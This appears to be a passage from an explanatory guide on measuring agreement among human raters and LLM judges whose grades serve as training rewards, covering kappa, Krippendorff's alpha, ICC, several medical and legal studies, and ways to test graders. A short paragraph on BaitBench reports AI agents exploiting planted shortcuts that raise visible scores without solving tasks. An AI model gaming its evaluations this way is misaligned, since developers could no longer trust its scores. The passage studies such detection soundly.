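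Kappa is also less precise when one label is rare. In the example, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.77 for the strong policy and 0.68 to 0.92 for the weaker one. To find out whether raters agree on failures, a developer therefore needs enough failing answers in the sample.

### Scales, missing ratings and averages

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, which makes little sense when raters use a scale. Cohen's *weighted kappa*, from a 1968 paper of that name, gives larger penalties to larger disagreements:

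$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of outputs that the first rater puts in category $i$ and the second in category $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The penalty $w_{ij}$ is zero when the two categories match, and is commonly the square of the distance between them.

Suppose two doctors rate 100 answers as poor, fair or good. Each rates 30 poor, 40 fair and 30 good, and they agree on 80 answers. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 however far apart they were on the other 20. Weighted kappa with squared penalties is 0.83 if they were one step apart on all 20, and 0.33 if one said "poor" and the other "good" every time.

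*Krippendorff's alpha*, which the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff developed from 1970 onwards, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings drawn from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, such as match or mismatch for labels and squared difference for scores. Alpha works with any number of raters and doesn't require everyone to rate everything, which suits labelling projects where each doctor sees only some of the answers. For two raters, alpha is usually close to kappa. In the example above, alpha is 0.45 for the strong policy and 0.80 for the weaker one.

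The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures the reliability of numerical scores in the strict statistical sense, as the share of variance due to real differences. If $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance between answers and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of a single rater's error, the reliability of one rater and of the mean of $k$ raters are

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}$$

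*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an earlier study in which clinicians scoring medical answers had an ICC of 0.43. If that is the reliability of one clinician, the mean of three clinicians' scores would have a reliability of 0.69, and the mean of ten would have 0.88. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether it describes one rater or an average.

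Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out several forms of the intraclass correlation in *Intraclass Correlations* (1979). Some forms count it as disagreement when one rater is always two marks harsher than another, and others ignore that difference. The forms that ignore it are enough for GRPO if one rater's standards apply to every rollout in a group, but a developer who turns scores into a pass or fail needs a form that counts it.

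Combining raters also raised agreement on pass/fail labels in the German study, where the mean kappa was 0.61 between two physicians and 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. When a developer tests a judge against a majority of physicians, the fair human comparison is 0.71, because the judge should match the majority more often than it would match any one physician.

### Cut-offs are conventions

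Researchers often compare an agreement coefficient with a fixed threshold. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses the common rule that Krippendorff's alpha should exceed 0.67. Krippendorff recommended 0.80 and allowed 0.667 for tentative conclusions. In another popular scale, published in 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch called a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary.

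No calculation shows that labels become usable at 0.67. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement in the example above is "moderate" for one policy's answers and "substantial" for the other's, although the raters disagree on ten answers in each set. Alpha for the German physicians was 0.60, below the 0.67 threshold. But that figure describes individual physicians' ratings, and the formula for averages suggests that the average of ten physicians' ratings has a reliability of about 0.94. A threshold makes sense only if it is set for a stated purpose and applied to the labels a developer will use.

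### How often do raters agree?

The best-known figures come from early work on training language models with human preferences. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that labellers and researchers preferred the same summary about 77% of the time. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so correcting for chance gives about 0.54 and 0.46.

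Those labellers were mostly contractors choosing between short texts. Experts who spend much longer on a comparison don't agree more often. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared documents, spreadsheets and other work products from their own occupations. A comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

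Clinicians also differ over what a good medical note should contain. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had two clinicians write separate rubrics for each of 823 patient encounters. A language model then used each rubric to rank ten AI-written notes on the encounter. For the first four versions of the note-writing system, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was typically between 0.47 and 0.57. Ignoring ties, this means 74% to 79% of pairs of notes were in the same order in both rankings. For the last three versions, tau fell to between 0.38 and 0.43.

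Shah and colleagues attribute the fall to better notes. At least a quarter of the later notes scored 100%, so there were fewer differences between notes to agree about. Kappa falls for a similar reason when nearly every answer passes, and developers should expect measured agreement to fall as a policy improves. The company that makes the system funded the study. A language model applied the rubrics, so tau measures how much the clinicians' criteria differ, not whether two clinicians would score a note alike.

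Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers in HealthBench met one of 34 general rubric criteria. Most answers had two verdicts on a criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance agreement would be about 65% and kappa about 0.38.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of Chinese physicians on 82,500 yes/no verdicts. It reports agreement as macro-F1, which averages how well the groups agree on the items an answer meets and how well they agree on the items it misses. The mean was 0.77, with a range of 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which AI model had written the answers. Both groups marked about half the items as met, so the mean corresponds to roughly 77% agreement and a kappa of about 0.54. HealthBench's physicians agreed about as often, but more of their agreement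 could have been due to chance.

The German physicians agreed more often, on 84.1% of answers. Their task was simpler because each question had a short reference answer and they could abstain if they lacked the expertise. Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of the calculation, which probably raised the agreement rate, since physicians abstained more on questions they found hard.

Agreement is higher still for total scores. Lee and colleagues asked two groups of Korean lawyers to check whether AI-written analyses of 44 court cases covered the issues in each judgment and reached the court's conclusions. Alpha between the groups' total scores was 0.87. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the two graders who marked each of 570 students in a computer-vision exam.

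| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a clinical answer is correct | 84% | 0.61 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a case's rubric item | about 77% | about 0.54 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which work product is better | 71% | about 0.42 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer meets a general criterion | about 78% | about 0.38 |
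| Shah and colleagues | How notes rank under two clinicians' rubrics | 69–79% | 0.38–0.57 (tau) |
| Lee and colleagues | Total score for a legal analysis | – | 0.87 (alpha) |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Total exam mark | – | 0.87 (correlation) |

The estimate for GDPval assumes that chance agreement is 50%, although its experts could also call a tie.

Disagreements over single items partly cancel out in a total score, so the two figures of 0.87 don't show that lawyers and exam graders agree much better on each point. The legal cases had about seven issues each. If a score were the sum of seven equally weighted items that all measured the same skill, a reliability of only about 0.49 per item would give the total a reliability of 0.87. Half of the legal score also depends on whether the AI predicted the court's final order, which is easy to check.

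Graders can also differ considerably when their marks have a correlation of 0.87. The two exam graders differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. On a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students, the average difference was 5.13 marks out of about 65, nearly the same proportion.

A developer who uses a rubric's total score as the reward needs to know how closely raters agree on that total. To find ambiguous items, the developer needs to know how closely raters agree on each item.

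### What goes with higher agreement

Agreement depends on what raters are asked to judge. The German physicians who reached an alpha of 0.60 on whether answers were correct reached only 0.21 on whether the questions were easy, medium or hard. They had a reference answer and written criteria for judging correctness, but they judged difficulty by impression.

*Specific criteria.* The legal guidelines specified what lawyers should count as a match. If the court had ordered a payment, for instance, the AI's answer had to give the exact amount and the date from which interest was due. The rubrics in *ClinConsensus* are also fairly specific. About 42% of their items apply to a single case, and many name a drug, a dose or a laboratory threshold. Kappa was higher for these rubrics than for HealthBench's general criteria. Specificity may explain the difference, but the physicians, patients and AI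 models were also different.

HealthBench data give only weak support for rewriting criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement on criteria with more evaluative language, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation. Differences among the 34 criteria that physicians applied explained 4% to 7%. All 34 are general enough to apply to many conversations, so the data can't show what would happen with criteria written for one case.

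Physicians in HealthBench agreed more on answers that were clearly good or bad than on those in between. This is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by how many physicians passed it. The pattern was weaker but still present when they left the verdict being examined out of that measure. Zheng and colleagues found low agreement on plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. The remark "bicarbonate should be given cautiously" is a borderline answer of this kind.

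*Complete information.* A separate panel of physicians had tagged some HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians grading the responses disagreed on 28.0% of verdicts when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. One likely explanation is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know, but fill in missing facts about a patient differently. If the bicarbonate question had left out the blood values, one doctor might have imagined a much sicker patient than another. A developer can prevent this disagreement by adding the facts to the prompt.

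None of these studies compares trained with untrained raters, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of training. In the computer-vision exam, ten fixed pairs of graders used the same rubric, and each pair marked about 57 students. The average difference within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks, which suggests that graders in some pairs interpreted the rubric more similarly than graders in others. Training might reduce these differences.

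Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The physicians had similar overall standards but applied them differently to particular answers. Training that only made strict raters more lenient would therefore have done little to reduce disagreement. Practice on borderline examples, with a discussion of why each one passes or fails, seems more likely to help.

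Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model leaves 81.8% of the variance unexplained, and they treat it as noise in the physicians' judgements. This overstates the noise. The model has no term for the individual answer, so the unexplained variance also includes differences between answers that physicians agreed about. For yes/no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18 here, or 61%.

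### Does one rater stay consistent over time?

Two doctors can disagree because they hold different opinions or because each would sometimes give a different verdict on another day. Agreement between raters can't separate these causes. Suppose all the HealthBench physicians had the same usual verdict on each case, but each independently departed from it 12.6% of the time. Two physicians would then disagree on 22% of cases ($2 \times 0.126 \times 0.874$), about as often as they really did, without any lasting difference of opinion. That rate of inconsistency is plausible, since Yagubyan measured a mean flip rate of 13.6% for two LLM judges.

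If physicians disagree because they are inconsistent in this way, a majority vote of three would recover the usual verdict about 96% of the time. If they hold stable but different opinions, adding raters will only give a better estimate of how opinion is divided, and the developer has to clarify the criterion or choose between the opinions.

HealthBench can't show which explanation is right, because no physician graded the same case twice. The best evidence that Borgohain and Mariathas cite comes from pathology. In one study, pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study, agreement on atypia between pathologists was 48%. Because pathologists were so inconsistent in their own diagnoses, high agreement between them would have been surprising.

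Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53% figure to suggest that individual physicians' inconsistency with themselves might make up 20% to 40% of the variance left unexplained in their study. This is a guess, because atypia is an unusually difficult category and a biopsy is very different from a chatbot's answer. They recommend testing it directly by showing each physician the same case in separate sessions.

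A developer can run this test with little extra work by putting some answers back into each rater's queue a few weeks later, without saying which ones, and calculating kappa between the rater's two sets of labels. The sample should include borderline answers, since almost anyone can repeat an easy verdict. The gap also has to be long enough for raters to forget their first labels, or the test will measure their memory.

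## What should a grader match when its human raters disagree?

When two qualified raters label an output differently, what the grader should output depends on why they disagree. One rater may have made a mistake, such as overlooking the line where an answer uses the patient's weight. The rubric may not settle the case, as when two doctors differ over whether "bicarbonate should be given cautiously" counts as an explanation. Or the raters may have different values. One doctor might think a chatbot should never give a dose to someone who may not be a clinician, while another thinks withholding it does more harm.

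| Cause | What the developer is likely to see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A rater changes the label on a second look | Use the majority of several raters, or have a reviewer correct the label |
| Unsettled rubric | Raters repeat their labels but interpret the criterion differently | Decide the case, rewrite the criterion and label again |
| Differing values | Raters interpret the criterion the same way and still disagree | Choose whose judgement to follow, or record how opinion divides |

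A written rule can also end a disagreement over values. If the rubric requires a dose, both doctors can check whether the answer gives one, whatever they think of the requirement. But someone has to choose the rule, and collecting more labels won't settle what it should be.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to settle a rubric in advance. Before writing criteria for 872 Chinese legal questions, experts agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, such as missing facts and laws that differ between jurisdictions. Each yes/no criterion tests a single requirement, so citing a law and applying it to the facts are separate items. Several experts independently drafted criteria for each question, then merged their drafts. The reference answers and rubrics cost about $154,000, or $177 per question.

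A developer with an existing rubric can start with its least reliable items. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading tool by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), measures agreement separately for each criterion. It also lets a judge answer "cannot assess" when an output lacks the necessary information. Human raters could use the same option, because forced guesses create disagreements unrelated to the output's quality.

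### The Thai bar examination

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) traced a large disagreement to a gap in a rubric. The researchers held a mock Thai bar examination with three essay questions on commercial law and used five candidates' answers, 15 in all. Three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges scored each answer from 0 to 10, all working from the same question, model answer and official grading regulation.

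Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading judges: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Almost all of the gap came from one question:

| Answers | Alpha, three examiners | Alpha, three leading judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (5 answers) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 (5 answers) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Questions 1 and 3 together | 0.75 | 0.75 |
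| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

Question 2 was about when a company is bound by what its directors agree with outsiders. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the exception for people acting in good faith, which the model answer treats as decisive. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but the regulation doesn't specify how to classify reasoning that lacks a decisive citation. Examiner A gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

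The three examiners disagreed over how much the missing citation mattered. Carelessness doesn't explain the split, since all three accepted that the conclusions were correct. Neither does general harshness, because A's average score on the other 12 answers was 5.5, less than a point below B's and C's.

Of the 26 judges, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average score of at least 5, much closer to B's and C's scores than to A's. These 22 included large and small models from many companies. Three more judges averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. GPT-5.4 Nano had the lowest average, 2.33, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 5.5. No judge consistently scored the answers as A did.

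The leading judges did not quite agree with the majority either. They mostly gave the disputed answers 5.5 or 6, which under the regulation means "acceptable" reasoning. One answer received 1, 7 and 8 from the examiners, an average of 5.3, and 5.5, 5.5 and 6 from the leading judges. A developer who used the average as the reference label would consider the judges' scores nearly correct, although no examiner gave a score between 1 and 7.

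The choice of reading would affect training. Suppose a policy writes three answers to question 2: a complete one that earns 9, one that omits the citation, and one that reasons well but reaches the wrong conclusion and earns 3. If the answer without the citation earns 7, as it did from B, its advantage under GRPO is +0.27. If it earns 1, as it did from A, its advantage is −0.98, and training discourages it more than the answer with the wrong conclusion, whose advantage is −0.39.

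This study is very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Nearly all of the gap comes from three answers and one examiner. Without those answers, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. With only three examiners, it is impossible to tell whether A's reading is rare in the profession or shared by half of all examiners. The examiners also had no practice session together, by design, and a short discussion might have resolved the disagreement.

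Even so, the case shows a risk in choosing the judge that agrees most with a panel, because that method favours the majority's reading wherever the rubric leaves a gap. If the Bar Council later ruled that A was right, the chosen judge would be wrong on every answer of this kind. The developer could add the ruling to the judge's instructions, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues did not test whether judges would follow it.

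### Why people prefer different answers

Many reward models learn from people's choices between two chatbot answers, often with no detailed rubric. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of such choices. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Weighted kappa was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

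Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs and classified the likely causes. The table lists every cause they found in at least 10% of either sample. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
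| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| An error in one of the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether the request was safe to answer | 16% | 0% |

Rater mistakes would fall mainly under disagreements over errors in the answers, where one rater may have missed a false statement that another noticed. But that category also includes cases where raters saw the same error and disagreed about how much it mattered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes.

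That conclusion depends on causes the researchers inferred from the answers without asking the raters. If one answer is longer than the other and a rater clicks carelessly, the result looks like a disagreement about length. The classification was also somewhat uncertain. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

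Ordinary reward models' scores show little sign of disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. The model's scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on which was better, and still by 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. A policy trained against this model would learn one side's preference almost as strongly as if all the raters shared it.

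Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores instead of a single number. These models were better at distinguishing pairs on which raters disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. The area under the ROC curve rose by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer would still have to turn each distribution into one reward, or leave the cases where raters disagree out of training.

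### Is disagreement noise or information?

Averaging the raters' scores gives an algorithm such as GRPO the single reward it needs for each rollout, and it reduces the raters' independent errors. Some disagreement is error of this kind, as when the pathologists in the previous section failed to repeat their own diagnoses.

Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People can also form a preference on the spot that depends on how the question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that raters do the same when judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful or politically neutral.

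In existing datasets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, but they report that the inconsistency leaned in one direction. That also counts against simple averaging, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

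The opposing view is that averaging ratings can erase a legitimate answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example that Malaysia's year of independence could be 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. They showed 20 Malaysians chatbot answers to 107 questions on local issues. Each question had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so keeping only the top answer would have discarded one that most raters accepted.

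This figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. But the result does show a problem with forced choices. A grader that has to pick a winner between two acceptable answers creates a difference in reward that the raters didn't intend. Passing or failing each answer separately gives both the same reward, so training favours neither.

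Having raters label the same outputs again, as the previous section described, shows how much of the disagreement comes from individual raters' inconsistency, but not whether the rest comes from an unclear criterion or a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the developer meant something else. The developer therefore also has to ask raters for their reasons. It makes sense to check consistency first, then clarify the rubric, and treat only the remaining disagreement as a matter of values.

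### Could the judge replace one of the raters?

A developer who uses a panel of raters as the reference can check whether the judge agrees with the raters as often as they agree with each other, as Patwardhan and colleagues did for the automated grader in *GDPval*. But the two agreement rates alone don't show whether the difference between them is due to chance, or how large a difference is acceptable.

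Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this. The tester sets one rater aside and measures how closely that rater's labels match those of the remaining raters. The tester then measures how closely the judge's labels match the same raters on the same outputs. The judge wins the comparison if there is enough evidence that it does at least as well as the absent rater, allowing for a small margin. After repeating this for all $m$ raters, the tester calculates the winning rate:

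$$\omega = \frac{\text{number of raters against whom the judge wins}}{m}$$

The judge passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5. The margin is included because a judge is much cheaper than a person, and a larger margin makes the test easier to pass.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the test to six judges in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning. The sample had 45 answers to 15 exam cases. For each case, a person wrote one answer alone, a person wrote another with AI help, and an AI model wrote the third. Five reviewers shared the marking, with three scoring each answer without knowing who had written it. The person who wrote each case also scored its answers.

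Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did well on simple measures. Its scores differed from the three reviewers' average by 10.8 points out of 100. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for an answer were 23.9 points apart on average. If the reviewers' scores are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would have differed from the average by about 13 points, slightly more than the judge did.

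The alternative annotator test gave a less favourable result. With the case author's score as the reference, GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written answers with a winning rate of 0.60, but its winning rate on model-written answers was 0.00. Its correlation with the human scores was also lower on model-written answers (0.64 against 0.76), and the other five judges' winning rates fell too.

For training, the result on model-written answers matters more, because a policy's rollouts are all model-written. But each reviewer marked only about nine of these answers on average, while Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 outputs per rater. A judge needs positive evidence to win, so even a good one could fail on so few answers. The judge's pass is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

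The original test requires the same raters to label every output, which large labelling projects rarely manage. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and compares the agreement of the mixed panel, $R_m$, with that of the human panel, $R_h$. By default, the judge passes if

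$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95% of the draws. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, for instance, replacing one label in three may lower it by up to 0.04.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 35% of the combinations. The rate rose to 47% when a judge counted as passing if any of up to five prompting methods worked, although more attempts also give more chances to pass by luck. Judges could fail even when the human raters agreed closely. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha was 0.90 for the human panel, but no higher than 0.61 once a judge's label replaced one of the human labels.

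Low human agreement can make the test too easy to pass. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Human alpha was 0.28 on their sample of MultiPref.

A judge can also pass by agreeing with the majority. When Omar and colleagues simulated raters from a larger and a smaller group with different views, judges that agreed with the larger group usually passed. The Thai results suggest how this happens. Replacing any one examiner with Claude 4.6 Opus raises the panel's alpha, from 0.36 to 0.39 for B, 0.44 for C and 0.72 for A, the dissenter. Omar and colleagues suggest that developers who want a judge to reflect each group's view should test it separately against each group's labels.

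### Agreement among judges is weak evidence

Human labels are expensive, so a developer might instead ask several LLM judges and trust the verdicts they agree on. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 human raters.

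Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted the result into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With $k = 9$ and $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

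The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimates that the majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer would need human labels to know which judge was best. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and counted any departure from the human majority as an error. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, but because the judges tend to make the same ones, their agreement still adds little evidence.

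Judges can also disagree about whether an AI agent cheated. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the visible score without solving the real problem. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each of 1,258 attempts had exploited a shortcut. They agreed on 93.6% of them (kappa = 0.87). Agreement was lowest on a task with random data (kappa = 0.52), because the judges differed over how much of a gain could be luck.

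Prasad and colleagues then compared the judges with human labels on a small set of difficult cases. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25 cases left after excluding unclear verdicts, or 76%. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, but in five of those 23 both contradicted the human label. A third judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with each of the other two on more than 93% of all the attempts, but this doesn't show that the verdicts were right, since all three could share the same errors.

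Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so the 76% figure doesn't estimate the judges' overall accuracy, and some of the human labels could be wrong. A random sample would give a fairer estimate but would contain few difficult cases if most attempts were easy to judge. A developer who wants to know both how often a judge is wrong and where it fails needs human labels for a random sample and for a separate set of hard cases.

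## How can a grader be tested on cases its labels never covered?

Developers usually check a grader by setting aside a random sample of the labelled outputs and comparing the grader's verdicts with the labels. This can't reveal errors on a kind of output that nobody labelled, because the sample has the same gaps as the full set. Suppose doctors have labelled 400 answers on item 2 of the bicarbonate rubric, which covers the dose of about 150 mEq, and none of the answers is in Spanish. Any sample of 80 will contain no Spanish answers either, so a grader that rejects every Spanish answer could still score 100%.

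Rare kinds of answer cause nearly the same problem. If four of the 400 answers give the dose in grams, the sample has a 41% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one and the judge gets it wrong, accuracy falls by only about one percentage point.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes such a gap in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In both the training and test data, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the first sentence implies the second. A model can learn to treat these words as a sign that the first sentence doesn't imply the second, and this will raise its test score.

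Labels can also lack examples of failure. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) argues that reward models for robots penalise bad behaviour too little because they learn from data with few explicit failures. On simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object, three of these models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better only 72% to 77% of the time.

### Count the labels for each kind of output

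A developer can find many gaps by listing the kinds of output a policy might produce and counting the labels for each. For item 2, the (invented) counts might look like this:

| Kind of answer | Labelled as meeting item 2 | Labelled as not meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| English, dose in mEq | 220 | 176 |
| English, dose in grams | 3 | 1 |
| Spanish | 0 | 0 |
| Two contradictory doses | 0 | 0 |
| No dose, only a claim to meet the rubric | 0 | 0 |

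The developer estimates the false-negative rate from the first column and the false-positive rate from the second. These estimates are imprecise when the counts are small, since even 20 correct verdicts in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 14%.

The list can include only cases the developer thinks of, but a systematic layout helps. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces *CheckList*, a method for testing language software that uses a grid with the software's abilities along one side and types of test along the other. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

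Counting can also show where to create new cases. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) collected mathematics answers to test answer checkers. Only 0.1% of them used set or interval notation, so Xin added 2,000 artificial answers in standard forms.

### Withhold a whole kind

If the labels cover several kinds of output, the developer can measure how well the grader handles an unfamiliar one by withholding all the labels for one kind, training the grader on the rest, and testing it on the kind left out. The developer then repeats this for each kind. If the grader is an LLM judge that needs no training, the developer writes the prompt, chooses examples and sets the pass mark without using the withheld labels.

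*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) applied this test to a system that predicts which LLM judges will be reliable and combines their scores. The system learned from all but one source of data and then graded outputs from the withheld source. In one experiment, it beat every alternative on all three withheld sources. In another, it did well on three sources but less well on SummEval, a collection of summaries.

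*xVerify* (2025) introduced a trained answer checker and tested it on both an ordinary test set and a second set with a broader mix of samples, to see whether the checker's accuracy would carry over.

Good results on withheld kinds of cases are encouraging, but they cover only kinds that somebody thought to label. To find out how the judge will handle other kinds, such as Spanish text, the developer needs new cases.

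### Alter answers whose verdict is known

A tester can create new cases without asking a doctor to label them by editing an answer that already has a trusted label. For example, Answer C recommends 150 mEq of bicarbonate. If the tester rewrites this as 12.6 grams of sodium bicarbonate, the dose is the same, so the answer should still meet item 2. If the tester changes the dose to 1,500 mEq, the answer should fail. A judge that rejects the first version or accepts the second is wrong.

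Gardner and colleagues recommend changes that reverse the verdict. They call a group of such variants a *contrast set*, and count a model as consistent only if it gets every example in the set right. On ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 examples.

Gardner and colleagues also advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing the variants, because the test would then target that model's quirks. This makes sense for comparing models, but a developer about to train against one grader wants to find its quirks. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that in either case the method can show that a model fails, but not that it is sound.

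Even a small set of variants can reveal a fault that is not apparent from overall accuracy. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a test of an LLM grader that compares final answers with a key. The 473 constructed cases included right answers, wrong answers, integers that were off by one, and 100 empty answers. The grader made three errors (0.6%), all of them on empty answers that it accepted, so its error rate was 3% on empty answers and zero on everything else. A rule that marks empty answers wrong removes the problem.

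Xin's audit used the same idea on a much larger scale. Xin started with 4,990 known answers, applied 43 kinds of change, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checkers, two of which were configurations of one library, math-verify. The table gives the share of equivalent answers that each checker accepted, counting only the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

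| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three-step check (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
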